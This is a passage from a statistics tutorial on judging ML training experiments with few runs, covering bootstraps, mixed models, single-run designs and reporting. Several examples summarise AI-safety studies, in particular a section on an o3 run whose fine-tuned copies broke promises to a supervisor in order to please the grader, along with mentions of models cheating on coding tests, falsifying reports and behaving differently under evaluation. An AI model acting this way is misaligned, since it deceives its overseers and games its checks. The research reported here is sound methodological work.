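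With eight runs there are only 2⁸ = 256 patterns of heads and tails, so software can try them all. In this dataset, 12 patterns give a larger ratio than the real one and 8 give exactly the same ratio. The usual formula counts only the larger ones, which gives a p-value of 0.047. Counting the ties as well, as a permutation test does, gives 0.078. The method is too coarse to use here, because the treatment of ties determines whether the p-value is below 0.05.

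MacKinnon and Webb (2017), in *The Wild Bootstrap for Few (Treated) Clusters*, advise using more than two possible multipliers when there are 11 or fewer clusters. A common choice is to multiply each run's residuals by one of six values, which gives about 1.7 million combinations for eight runs and largely removes the problem of ties.

Ordinary clustered standard errors and the wild bootstrap both fail badly when one arm has very few runs, such as when the team compares one new run with seven ordinary ones. The new arm's average is then just that run's rate, so its residuals sum to zero and the clustered formula treats the arm as if it had no run-to-run variation. The CR1 standard error is about a third of the correct size, which would produce false positives about 44% of the time. The wild bootstrap errs in the opposite direction. The new run dominates the difference, so nearly every artificial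 ratio is close to the real one or to its negative, and the p-value is almost never small.

MacKinnon and Webb simulated data with 14 clusters and varied how many received the treatment. The wild bootstrap almost never found an effect with one treated cluster and found far too few with two. It was nearly accurate with three, which they call a coincidence of having 14 clusters. When the arms were closer to equal, it gave slightly too many false positives. A version that doesn't assume a zero effect in step 1 gives far too many false positives with one treated cluster but works very well when the arms are nearly equal. They also found that reversing signs score by score, instead of run by run, can work surprisingly well with two treated clusters if all clusters are about the same size. Training similar numbers of runs in each arm is a simpler way to avoid the problem.

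### Mixed models

A *mixed model* is a regression that treats some effects as random draws from a distribution and estimates how widely they vary. For scores of 0 or 1, a suitable one is

$$\log\frac{q_{rp}}{1-q_{rp}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T_r + u_r + v_p + w_p T_r,$$

where $q_{rp}$ is the probability that run $r$ endorses the false claim in prompt $p$, and the other symbols have the same roles as in the earlier variance formula, but on the log-odds scale. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the effect of the new method. In the notation of the R package lme4, the model is

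```
score ~ new + (1 | run) + (1 + new | prompt)
```

If the team samples several responses to each prompt, it should add `(1 | run:prompt)` for the quirks of particular runs on particular prompts.

The term for runs is essential. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, recommend mixed models for comparing systems that researchers have trained several times with different settings. But the model in their main significance test has a random effect for each test sentence and none for each trained model. It therefore treats two scores from the same model as no more alike than two scores from different models, once it has allowed for the sentences. For a claim about training methods, this has the same flaw as a paired prompt-level analysis. (Their analysis of where the variation comes from does include a random effect for a training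 setting.)

The team also has to give each run a unique label. If it numbers the runs 1 to 4 in both arms, the software will treat ordinary run 1 and new run 1 as the same run. Their shared run effect then cancels out of the comparison, and the standard error drops to roughly the prompt-level one.

Mixed models can also give p-values that are too small when there are few runs. With 400 prompts per run, fitting the model is nearly the same as analysing the log-odds of the eight run-level rates. A t-test on those log-odds gives a p-value of 0.06, as before. But software for logistic mixed models usually calculates the p-value from the normal distribution, which would give about 0.008 here. A *likelihood ratio test*, which compares how well the model fits with and without $\beta_1$, gives about 0.025, but with eight runs it produces false positives about 10% of the time. To get a more accurate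 p-value, the team can simulate many datasets from the fitted model with $\beta_1$ set to zero and compare the real result with those.

The estimated variation between runs can also be exactly zero by chance, and the model then becomes a prompt-level analysis without warning. If the true design effect is 2 and the team has three runs per arm, then about 26% of the time the observed spread between runs will be smaller than sampling noise alone would predict, and the software will typically report zero. The team should check this estimate before trusting the p-value.

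Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, chose not to use a mixed model as their planned regression for similar reasons. They tested whether models refuse more often when a prompt appears to be part of an evaluation. Their prompts were versions of 20 underlying items, which they judged too few to estimate the variation between items reliably. They based their main results on a simple paired test across items and used the more complex models as checks. Their claims are about particular checkpoints, so items were the right units. A training experiment with eight runs has even less information for estimating the variation between runs.

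The coefficient of a logistic mixed model is the change in log-odds for a given run and prompt, which is larger than the change in the log-odds of the average rate. In the team's data, the average rates differ by about 0.55 on the log-odds scale. If prompts vary with a standard deviation of 2 on that scale, the coefficient would be about 0.85. To report the effect in percentage points, the team should use the model to predict each method's average rate across runs and prompts.

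### What a prior does

A Bayesian mixed model starts with a *prior*, a distribution describing what the team believes about each quantity before seeing the data. The model can't estimate the variation between runs as exactly zero unless the prior favours that value, and its intervals allow for uncertainty about that variation. With few runs, however, the prior strongly influences the result.

The run-level rates give six degrees of freedom for estimating the run-to-run standard deviation. Suppose the team's prior adds another ten, as a pilot of 11 runs of one method would. If the prior is centred on a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% interval for the effect is −21 to −3 points. If it is centred on 10 points, the interval is −26 to +2, so the choice of prior determines whether the interval excludes zero. With 20 runs per arm and the same averages and spread, the two intervals would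 be −16 to −8 and −17 to −7, and the choice would hardly matter.

This influence is useful when the prior comes from real measurements of the same behaviour. A team that has already trained 20 models with a similar procedure knows much more about run-to-run variation than it could learn from four runs per arm. The team should fix its prior in advance and report the result under at least one wider prior. A vague prior doesn't add information. For the run-level rates, one standard vague prior reproduces the t-test's interval exactly, and another gives −27 to +3 points.

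### The Multi-Bootstrap

Sellam and colleagues designed the *Multi-Bootstrap* to test whether a difference between training methods would hold for new runs and new prompts. It resamples both:

1. For each arm, make a table with a row for every prompt and a column for every run. Each cell holds the average score of that run on that prompt.
2. Draw runs at random from each arm, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original arm. Some runs will appear more than once and others not at all. If the runs are paired, draw whole pairs.
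3. Draw prompts in the same way, and use the same draw for every run in both arms. If prompts are related, draw whole scenarios.
4. Average the selected cells in each arm and subtract one average from the other.
5. Repeat at least 1,000 times.

The middle 95% of the differences serves as a confidence interval. Sellam and colleagues calculate a one-sided p-value as the share of differences that are in the opposite direction to the hypothesised effect.

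The method suits their gender bias experiment, which had 25 runs per arm. The correlation between the models' errors and the gender balance of real occupations was 0.192 for BERT models pretrained from scratch on text with randomly swapped pronouns, and 0.256 for already trained copies given a shorter period of extra training on such text.

Each of the p-values given earlier for this difference suits a different claim. The 0.132, from resampling both runs and occupations, applies to new runs and new occupations. The 0.005, from resampling only runs, applies to new runs tested on these 60 occupations. The 0.053, from resampling only occupations, applies to these particular models tested on new occupations. A researcher has to pick the claim before seeing the p-values. The results support training from scratch fairly strongly for these 60 occupations but only weakly for occupations in general.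 All three p-values are one-sided, and the two-sided values would be roughly double. The 0.005 is based on only about 5 of 1,000 bootstrap samples, so more samples would make it more precise.

The theorem that supports resampling assumes many runs and many prompts. Resampling underestimates the variance between runs by about 4% with 25 runs per arm, but by 25% with four. It also doesn't raise the cut-off for significance when there are few runs, as the t-test does. For the eight runs in the team's experiment, resampling only the runs gives a one-sided p-value of 0.004, while the t-test gives 0.03. Resampling the prompts as well would raise the 0.004 a little, but with unrelated prompts most of the gap would remain.

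Resampling at two levels has become common in studies with few seeds. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (Mahmood, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on long records of people's daily behaviour and calculated confidence intervals by resampling both the training seeds and the participants or households. Its main analyses had about 50 participants and 40 households but only five seeds. Resampling five seeds underestimates the variance between them by a fifth, although this makes little difference if the seeds contribute only a small part of the total error. The paper also includes a useful check of whether the effect has the same direction in all five seeds.

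### When the intervention changes the spread

An intervention can change how much runs vary as well as their average rate. In Feng and colleagues' study, for instance, the penalty on drifting from the starting model cut the standard deviation of admission rates from 18.9 points to 8.9.

The usual remedy is *Welch's t-test*, which estimates each arm's variance separately and reduces the degrees of freedom when the variances differ. In the team's experiment, the arms have similar spreads, so Welch's test has 5.9 degrees of freedom instead of 6. With four runs per arm and Feng and colleagues' two standard deviations, it would have about 4.3, and the cut-off would rise from 2.4 to 2.7 standard errors. The team can use Welch's test by default because it loses few degrees of freedom when the spreads are equal.

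Unequal spreads are more harmful when the arms also differ in size. Suppose three runs of a new method have a standard deviation of 19 points and 12 runs of the ordinary method have one of 9 points. The classic t-test pools the two variances and gives most of the weight to the 12 steadier runs, so its standard error is about 7 points when the correct one is about 11. A permutation test of the difference in averages has a similar problem, because it tests whether the method changes anything at all, including the spread. A team that wants to test only the average can use Welch's ratio as the test statistic for each relabelling, which makes the test less sensitive to differences in spread.

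Sometimes an intervention works so well that every run in its arm gets the same score. If all four new models had endorsed no false claims, the estimate of variation would come entirely from the ordinary arm, and Welch's test would have three degrees of freedom. The difference would still be about ten standard errors from zero. But this analysis treats the new method as perfectly consistent, and four runs are too few to rule out an occasional bad one.

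A change in the spread across training runs can matter even if the average stays the same. Suppose a company trains one model and can't release it if it endorses more than 50% of false claims. If that rate is normally distributed across runs with an average of 39% and a standard deviation of 7.7 points, about 8% of runs would fail. Halving the standard deviation would lower that to about 0.2%.

Showing that the spread has changed takes many more runs than showing a change in the average. In the team's data, the variance in the ordinary arm is 1.2 times that in the new arm, but the 95% interval for this ratio runs from 0.08 to 19. For Feng and colleagues' penalty, the ratio is 4.5, and with 20 runs per arm the interval is roughly 1.8 to 11. These intervals depend heavily on the rates being normally distributed, so a team that makes a claim about the spread should confirm it with a more robust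 method, such as a t-test on each run's distance from its arm's median.

### Several outcomes

Once a team has trained its models, it can easily score them on ten behaviours instead of one. If the intervention affects none of the behaviours and the outcomes are independent, testing each at the 5% level gives about a 40% chance of at least one false positive. Correlation between the outcomes usually reduces that chance but doesn't eliminate it.

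The cleanest solution is to name one primary outcome in advance and treat the rest as exploratory. If several outcomes matter equally, the team can use the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of outcomes. *Holm's method* gives the same protection against false positives with more power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of outcomes, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

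With few runs, these corrections can make it impossible for a permutation test to reach significance. With four runs per arm, the smallest possible p-value is 0.029, but correcting for two outcomes requires 0.025 or less. The team can avoid this by testing all the outcomes together. For each of the 70 possible labellings of the runs, it calculates every outcome's t-statistic and records the largest absolute value. It then compares the absolute value of each actual t-statistic with these 70 maximums. Because each run keeps all its outcomes when its label changes, the test accounts for their correlations. The smallest possible p-value remains 0.029 however many outcomes there are, though each extra outcome makes it harder to reach.

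A single joint test can also check whether the intervention changed any outcome, but eight runs limit it severely. They leave six degrees of freedom for estimating how the outcomes vary together, so the standard test doesn't work with more than six outcomes and has very little power well before that limit. Regression tests of several coefficients at once, such as whether any of three interventions had an effect, are limited in the same way. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that ordinary clustered versions of these tests give more false positives as the number of coefficients grows. Pustejovsky and Tipton's corrected version rarely has this problem, but it often misses real effects.

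Combining several behaviours into one index avoids multiple tests but can hide changes that offset each other, such as fewer harmful answers and more needless refusals. Burnat and Davidson chose refusals and harmful completions as their two primary outcomes, made claims about each separately, and used a combined index only as a secondary check.

Using a second grader also adds a set of outcomes. When Burnat and Davidson rescored the same model responses with a different judge model, most of the significant differences between models disappeared. They attribute this to the judges measuring different things. One scored whether the model had helped with the harmful task, and the other scored whether the response contained unsafe content. The team should therefore choose its main grader before looking at the results, and report both sets of scores if it uses two.

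### Choosing a method

A run-level t-test is a good default for comparing two arms when every run is evaluated on the same prompts, regardless of the number of runs. The other methods are useful as checks or for designs that the t-test can't handle.

| Runs per arm | Main analysis | Useful additions | Methods to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Run-level t interval, extending 4.3 standard errors each side | Every run's rate; a prior from earlier runs | Permutation tests (p can't be below 0.33) and all bootstraps |
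| 3 | Run-level t-test | Bayesian model under two priors | Permutation tests at the 5% level; default clustered standard errors; mixed models with normal p-values |
| 4–5 | Welch's t-test | Permutation test; wild bootstrap with six multipliers | Multi-Bootstrap; default clustered standard errors; mixed models with normal p-values |
| 6–19 | Welch's t-test, or regression with CR2 or CR3 if the design is uneven | Permutation test; wild bootstrap; mixed model with simulated p-values | Default clustered standard errors if one arm has only a few runs |
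| 20 or more | Welch's t-test for these prompts; mixed model or Multi-Bootstrap for prompts like these | Tests of a change in spread | Any model without a run effect |

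## What can be concluded from one run per condition

The methods for analysing results all need at least two runs in some arm, because they estimate run-to-run variation by comparing runs that had the same treatment. Often each arm has only one run. For example, a developer may train a frontier model only once because training costs so much.

### Why more prompts don't help

Suppose a team trains one model with a new method and one with the ordinary method, then scores both on the same $P$ prompts. As the team adds prompts, the averages of $w$, $z$ and $\epsilon$ in the earlier expression for the difference $D$ shrink towards zero. With one run per arm, that leaves only the method's effect and the two run effects:

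$$D \to \tau + (u_{\text{new}} - u_{\text{old}}).$$

The team can measure this sum as precisely as it likes, but it can't separate the parts. A drop of 20 points could come from a method that lowers the rate by 20 points and two exactly average runs. It could also come from a method with no effect, a new run 8 points below average, and an ordinary run 12 points above. Adding any amount to $\tau$ and subtracting it from $u_{\text{new}}$ leaves the probability of every score unchanged, so no analysis of the scores can distinguish the two explanations. Statisticians say that the effect is *not identified*. A mixed model doesn't solve this problem. With one run per arm, software for logistic mixed models will typically estimate the run variance as zero and report a prompt-level standard error.

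Even when both runs use the same seed, the difference between the two models may be a poor guide to the method's average effect. On a fully deterministic set-up, that difference would be the exact effect of the method for that seed, apart from error due to the prompts. König and colleagues count random seeds as part of a training recipe, so this is a treatment effect by their definition. But other people will train with other seeds and hardware, and in Feng and colleagues' experiments even a change in rounding error made runs with the same seed diverge widely.

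### What the two models do show

The comparison is still good evidence that these two fixed checkpoints differ on prompts of this kind, which is enough to choose which one to release.

One run can also show that an outcome is possible. If an ordinary run ends with a rate of 50%, then ordinary training doesn't always keep the rate below 40%. We can't tell from that run how often ordinary training would exceed 40%.

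### Why checkpoints can't replace runs

Checkpoints from one training run are repeated measurements of that run, so a team with one run per arm can't treat them as a sample of independent runs, even if it has dozens. If a run's deviation from the average has variance $\sigma^2$ at every checkpoint, and the deviations at any two checkpoints have a correlation of $\phi$, the design effect formula applies with checkpoints in place of scores and $\phi$ in place of $\rho$. If $\phi$ is 0.8, averaging ten checkpoints reduces the variance only to $0.82\sigma^2$, and no number of them can reduce it below $0.8\sigma^2$. The team can't estimate $\phi$ or $\sigma^2$ from a single run, because all ten checkpoints could be about 12 points too high and still agree closely with each other.

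Checkpoints can show how a run developed, such as when a behaviour appeared, but a trend within one run can also be due to chance. In Feng and colleagues' main experiment, the standard deviation between runs grew from 6 points near the start to 18.5 at the end. If a run's early and late deviations are unrelated, the change within one run varies around the average change with a standard deviation of about 19 points. The rate in a single run would then have to change by about 38 points to show that the procedure changes the rate on average.

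A steady rise across four checkpoints is also weaker evidence than it looks. Four independent measurements with no underlying trend would be in rising order 1 time in 24. A run that drifts randomly up or down between checkpoints would show the same pattern 1 time in 8.

### Reward-seeking during one o3 training run

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. It tests whether the run made the model more *reward-seeking*, meaning inclined to do what it believes its grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else.

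Two copies of each checkpoint were fine-tuned on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool they needed to finish a coding task. At a late checkpoint, the first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%, a gap of 78 percentage points. At an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points.

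A larger experiment used harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and ran 14 coding tests on 36 fine-tuned copies of each of four checkpoints. The average gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Højmark and colleagues calculate a probability of 1.000 that the gap grew in each case.

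That probability accounts only for the sampling of responses, not for variation from fine-tuning, and each reported rate comes from a single fine-tuned copy. To check this variation, they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, with an older fine-tuning recipe. The results fell within a band of 4 to 6 points. They call this spread a lower bound because any two of the five document sets shared more than 80% of their documents. Based on their sample sizes, sampling noise alone would spread five identical models over nearly 6 points. The repeats therefore show no sign of variation from fine-tuning, but five runs can't rule out that it has a standard deviation of several points.

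Even so, the conclusion that the late checkpoint is more sensitive than the early one looks safe. In the promise test the gap grew by 62 points. That figure depends on four fine-tuned copies, and if each varies with a standard deviation of σ, the growth has a standard error of 2σ. Fine-tuning would have to vary by about 16 points before the growth stopped being significant. The early checkpoint's own gap of 16 points is much less secure, since a standard deviation of 6 points would be enough to explain it. (The same copies showed a similar pattern in a test about falsifying reports. This extends the result to another situation, but it doesn't repeat the fine-tuning.)

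The o3 run happened once. The late checkpoint is the early one plus more training, so that training did change this model. One run can't show whether another, with different random choices, would have changed in the same way, and testing more checkpoints or more fine-tuned copies wouldn't help. When the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other, the gaps changed comparatively little. This is evidence that the late model hadn't simply become more responsive to any such document, but it comes from the same run, so the result could still be peculiar to that run.

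Højmark and colleagues list the single run as a limitation. They conclude that reinforcement learning *can* increase reward-seeking, and one run is enough to support that. They also expect reward-seeking to grow as developers scale up reinforcement learning, which is a claim about other runs. A little evidence for this comes from two models that learned to cheat on coding tests during reinforcement learning at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In one test of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that cheats. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. Together with o3, three runs moved in the same direction, which would happen one time in four if each were equally likely to go either way. But the runs used different models and training tasks, so they aren't replicates.

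### How much variation would overturn a result

Readers can test a result from one run per arm by asking how large the run-to-run standard deviation σ would have to be to explain it. If σ is the same in both arms, the difference has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. A difference $d$ is then significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or about $2.77\sigma$. It therefore loses significance once

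$$\sigma > \frac{d}{2.77}.$$

For a difference of 0.20, the limit is 0.072, or 7.2 percentage points. (Here σ is the standard deviation of run-level rates, so it includes the noise from using a limited number of prompts.)

Feng and colleagues measured two spreads in their 20 models, one below this limit and one above it. The spread for solving puzzles was 4.7 points, which puts a 20-point difference 3.0 standard errors from zero (p = 0.003). For admitting failure, the spread was 18.5 points, so the same difference is only 0.8 standard errors from zero (p = 0.44). A difference in admitting failure would have to reach 51 points to be significant.

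### Borrowing a run-to-run variance

To go beyond the break-even calculation, the team needs a value of σ from somewhere else. Each source requires a different assumption.

| Source of the value | What the team must assume |
|---|---|
| More runs of the ordinary method | The new method doesn't change the spread |
| Smaller models | The spread doesn't depend on size |
| A similar recipe | The differences between the recipes don't affect the spread |
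| Repeated short continuations of one run | Little of the variation arises before the point where they start |

More runs of the ordinary method are usually the best choice, because they also give a better estimate of that method's average. With ten ordinary runs and one new run, a difference of about 2.4 standard deviations is significant. But the new method may vary more than the ordinary one, and a single new run can't show whether it does.

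The standard deviation measured on a small model can be a misleading guide to a larger one. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation of the solve rate was 4.7 points for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and 12.2 points for the model with 7 billion. A team that used the first figure for the larger model would have accepted a difference of 13 points as significant, when it should have required about 34.

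Variation between runs can differ even for models of similar size. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) fine-tuned two small models from different families on the same data with the same ten seeds. They measured how much better each model did on the original wording of test questions than on rewordings. The standard deviation of this gap across runs was 6.1 points for one model and 1.6 for the other.

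Short continuations forked from one saved state of a run miss any variation that arose before that state. Averaged over starting points, continuations can't vary more than complete runs do, so they usually underestimate the variation between complete runs. The continuations from one particular state can still vary unusually widely, as they did from one of Feng and colleagues' saved states. If a difference isn't significant even with an underestimate, it is unlikely to be significant with the correct value. If it is significant with an underestimate, it may not be with the correct value.

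A borrowed value is also uncertain if it comes from only a few runs. The team can allow for this by using a t-distribution:

| Runs behind the borrowed value | Difference needed, in standard deviations | Break-even for a 20-point difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Very many | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 3.3 |

These cut-offs allow for the small number of runs, but not for the possibility that the value comes from the wrong kind of run.

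### Adding a between-run component to an interval

With a few extra runs, researchers can estimate the variation between runs directly instead of borrowing an estimate from other work. To study what happens when test questions leak into training data, Opoku and Banahene fine-tuned four small models on 100 maths questions and compared each model's change in accuracy on those questions with its change on 100 others. This comparison cancels out any change that affects both sets equally, but the effect of leaking a question can still differ between runs.

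They first trained each model once and calculated intervals that allowed only for the choice of questions. They then trained each model three more times and added a between-run component to the interval:

$$t_3 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{4}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the effect among that model's own four runs, and $t_3$ is a random draw from a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. The interval combines many such draws with repeated resampling of the questions.

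The difference is clearest for Qwen2.5-1.5B. In its first run, leaking the questions raised accuracy by 17.5 points on rewordings the model had never seen, with an interval from 3.5 to 31.5. The next three runs gave 5.5, 17.0 and 21.5 points. The average across all four runs is 15.4 points, with an interval from just below zero to 31.0. This interval is slightly wider than the one from the first run because the first left out a source of error.

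The standard deviation of those four effects is 6.9 points. If the team had trained only the first model but had known this standard deviation, its interval would have been roughly −2 to 37 points.

### Other designs for expensive models

If a team can't repeat a large run, it can use a different design. König and colleagues compare the main options by four kinds of validity. *Statistical* validity means the estimate is reliable given the amount of data, and *internal* validity means it reflects cause and effect. *External* validity means the effect also holds for the models of interest, and *construct* validity means the experiment's treatment and outcome are the ones the question is about.

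| Design | Example | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Small proxy models | Test a change on 1 billion parameters instead of 90 billion | External: the effect may depend on size |
| Proxy treatments or outcomes | Fine-tune on some data instead of pretraining on it | Construct: this may be a different effect |
| Observational comparison | Compare published models with and without a feature | Internal: the models differ in other ways |
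| Many units inside one run | Vary which documents one run trains on | Internal: treating one unit may affect others |

A team can afford to train enough small proxy models to measure run-to-run variation, but it then has to assume that the effect carries over to large models, which it can check only by training some. König and colleagues cite developers who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. They also cite work in which small models became unreliable for choosing data once other training settings changed. Small models can't be used to study a behaviour that appears only above a certain size.

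Replacing the treatment can bias the result. Privacy researchers often estimate how much a model would reveal about its pretraining data by fine-tuning it repeatedly on some examples. König and colleagues argue that this overestimates the leakage, because models tend to forget examples they see once early in pretraining.

Observational comparisons of published models require almost no new training. But newer models may need less computation to reach a given benchmark score because their architectures are better or because their training data are more like the benchmark. Developers may also test several versions privately and publish only the best score. Adding more models doesn't remove either problem.

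König and colleagues use *single-run* for designs that treat many units inside one run, which is different from having one run per arm. They consider these designs statistically valid when there are many units, which is reasonable only for claims about that run. Opoku and Banahene's leaked questions are units of this kind, but the effect of leaking them ranged from 5.5 to 21.5 points across four runs of one model.

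König and colleagues suggest combining approaches where possible. For example, a team could estimate the effect from many small runs, then train one pair of large models to check whether the difference between them is similar. If it isn't, the team won't know whether model size or chance is responsible.

### Effects that seem too large or too obvious to repeat

A very large effect, or one with a known cause, sometimes doesn't need replication. In another of Opoku and Banahene's experiments, fine-tuning on leaked science questions raised accuracy on them by 49 points relative to other questions. Three more runs gave 46, 50 and 48 points. The cause was clear, since the model had memorised the answers and got every leaked question right. The phrase rule that 19 of Feng and colleagues' 20 runs followed perfectly is a similar case. Sengupta's model could see the next word because of a bug, and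 testing the code directly gave better evidence of this than more seeds would have. Repeating expensive runs in such cases takes resources away from experiments whose results are less predictable.

But even a large difference between two single runs can be due to chance. Feng and colleagues found a standard deviation of 34.9 points when models searched for shortest paths, and with that much variation even a 90-point difference wouldn't be significant. If runs fall into two groups, as they seemed to in the study of agents described earlier, two runs of the same procedure would differ by about 70 points nearly half the time.

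People also tend to notice large differences. If 20 methods have no effect and each is tried once, the best result will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above the true mean, just as the best of 20 seeds would be. For admitting failure, that is 35 points, and researchers can usually think of a mechanism to explain it afterwards.

A mechanism that seems obvious can also fail. Opoku and Banahene's first attempt to leak the science questions lowered accuracy on them by 18 points. The model had learned from the training examples to answer with a letter, but the test scored the text of each option. They recognised the failure because they had set a minimum effect for the leak beforehand. More seeds would probably have produced the same failure, so a proposed mechanism needs its own test.

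The disagreement is about how large σ is. If earlier runs have shown that a behaviour varies little between runs, or the training directly determines it, one run per arm can be convincing when the effect is large. There is much less reason to assume low variation for behaviours left over from earlier training. In that case, a team that can do only one more run should usually repeat the ordinary method. Two ordinary runs still give a very poor estimate of σ, but if the second scores about the same as the new model, the apparent effect could easily be chance.

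## Reporting a run-level experiment and checking a published one

Most of the calculations in the earlier sections need only a few numbers from each experiment, most importantly the rate for each run. Publishing these numbers lets readers redo the analysis without the guessing they would have to do if given only two averages and a p-value.

### A reporting template

The table below fills in a template for the invented experiment with four runs per arm. The team had to start one run twice.

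| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | On these 400 prompts, fine-tuning this base model by the new method gives a lower average rate of endorsing false claims than the ordinary method does |
| Unit of assignment | Training run |
| Runs started and finished | Ordinary: 4 started, 4 finished. New: 5 started, 4 finished |
| What differed between runs | Seed, data order and, for the new method, a freshly generated dataset for each run |
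| What all runs shared | Base model, hyperparameters, prompts, grader |
| Prompts and responses per run | 400 unrelated prompts, one response to each |
| Run-level rates | Ordinary: 30%, 42%, 36%, 48%. New: 22%, 34%, 20%, 32% |
| Run-to-run standard deviation | Ordinary: 7.7 points. New: 7.0 points |
| Effect and interval | −12 points, 95% interval −25 to +1 |
| Interval method | Welch's t-test on the eight run-level rates |
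| Exclusions | One new run stopped when its machine failed, and the team repeated it with the same seed. It left out no finished run |
| Fixed before training | Main outcome, number of runs, analysis |

The claim is limited to these 400 prompts because an interval calculated from run-level rates doesn't account for the choice of prompts. To make a broader claim, the team would need a wider interval and should explain how they calculated it under "interval method".

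The two rows on what differed and what was shared show how far the result extends. "Four seeds" alone leaves this unclear, because a seed can control the training, the sampling of responses or the choice of test questions. The table also includes the number of runs started so that readers can tell whether four finished runs came from four attempts or nine.

If the team has room for only one row, it should report the run-level rates, because readers can compute the standard deviations, the interval and a permutation test from those eight numbers. A file with one line per response, labelled by run and prompt, is better still, since it also lets readers check whether the runs differ consistently across prompts.

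An abstract can report the result in one sentence: "Over four training runs per method, the new method lowered the rate from 39% to 27% (difference −12 points, 95% interval −25 to +1)." Writing "over 3,200 responses" instead would be accurate but suggest far more evidence than the team has.

### Plotting every run

The usual figure for this experiment would be two bars, at 39% and 27%, with an error bar on each. If the caption doesn't say what the error bars show, they could be any of these for the ordinary method:

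| What the error bar shows | Length each side (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard error, counting all 1,600 scores as independent | 1.2 |
| Standard error, counting the four runs | 3.9 |
| Standard deviation between runs | 7.7 |
| 95% interval for the average, counting the four runs | 12.3 |

The longest is ten times the shortest, and all four are common ways to draw an error bar. Plotting the runs avoids the ambiguity, because a dot for each run needs no convention:

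```
          20%       30%       40%       50%
Ordinary            o     o     o     o
New       o o         o o
```

The plot also shows how the runs are distributed. The new method's four runs form two pairs, and none is near the average of 27%. This could easily be chance with so few runs, but a careful team would look for a reason, and a bar at the average would hide the pattern. A bar is more misleading when runs really do form two groups. The runs of the agents described earlier scored either very low or fairly high, so a bar would show about 0.52, a score that hardly any run came close to.

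The team should show the difference between the arms with its own interval. Readers tend to check whether the two arms' error bars overlap, which is a poor test even when the bars have labels, because two 95% intervals can overlap slightly when the difference is significant.

### How some 2026 papers state their units

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* studies what happens when developers withhold the training data for one skill and later put it back. The paper is unusually clear that its unit of replication is a training run from one seed. It also lists the number of seeds for each experiment, so readers can see that some results are based on many more seeds than others.

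The paper's main estimate is that a model needs far less data to regain a skill if it has made more general progress in the meantime. This estimate comes from 312 retraining experiments that branch off only 27 original runs. Because the analysis gives each original run its own term, the standard errors support a claim about other runs of this kind. They are more reliable for chess and web text, which have 12 and 11 original runs, than for strings that describe molecules, which have four.

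Another result in the same paper rests on one run per condition. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with most documents about the Rust programming language filtered out wrote Rust code that compiled 17.6% of the time, compared with 44.7% for an unfiltered model. The confidence intervals come from resampling the 212 programming tasks, so they show that these two models differ but don't account for variation between training runs. If the run-to-run standard deviation were above about 10 points, the 27-point difference would not be significant evidence that filtering in general lowers the compile rate.

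*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) uses the prompt as its unit of analysis. Nadaf fine-tuned a model on bad advice, which made it misbehave on unrelated questions, then repeated the fine-tuning while removing a small set of directions from the model's internal activations. The rate of misaligned responses fell from 27.7% to zero. The interval around the 27.7% runs from 21.3% to 34.6%. Because it accounts for the similarity of responses to the same prompt, it is about three and a half times as wide as it would be if the 2,100 responses were independent. This interval supports a claim about how these models behave on prompts like the 83 in the test.

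According to the main text, the 27.7% comes from three seeds, but the text doesn't give a rate for each seed or specify whether they are training seeds. If each arm had three training runs and every treated run scored zero, the drop would be significant as long as the untreated runs had a standard deviation below about 11 points.

Nadaf also removed a random set of directions of the same size, which left the rate at 27.5%. The interval for the ratio of the two rates is narrow, from 0.92 to 1.07, but it too covers only the choice of prompts. Nadaf notes that there was only one random draw. The experiment shows that this set made little difference, but a claim about random sets in general would have a sample size of one, because the unit would be the draw.

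In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) present EMERGE, a benchmark for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured how much eight kinds of bad behaviour increased, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 the worst possible result. Each of the 104 combinations of model and dataset had one fine-tuning seed. They computed intervals by resampling the test questions and acknowledge that these omit variation between training seeds, so the intervals support claims only about those 104 particular fine-tuned models.

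Domingues and colleagues nevertheless use these intervals to rank the eight original models by susceptibility, and count two neighbours as tied only if their intervals overlap. They warn that the full uncertainty is larger. How much this matters depends on the gap between the models' scores. Each score averages 13 fine-tunes, which reduces the effect of variation between runs. If one fine-tune's score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two models has a standard error of σ√(2/13), or about 0.39σ. Ministral-3-14B leads the next model by 0.26, which would remain significant unless σ were above about 0.34. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B are ranked as separate but differ by only 0.016, which would not be significant if σ were even slightly above 0.02.

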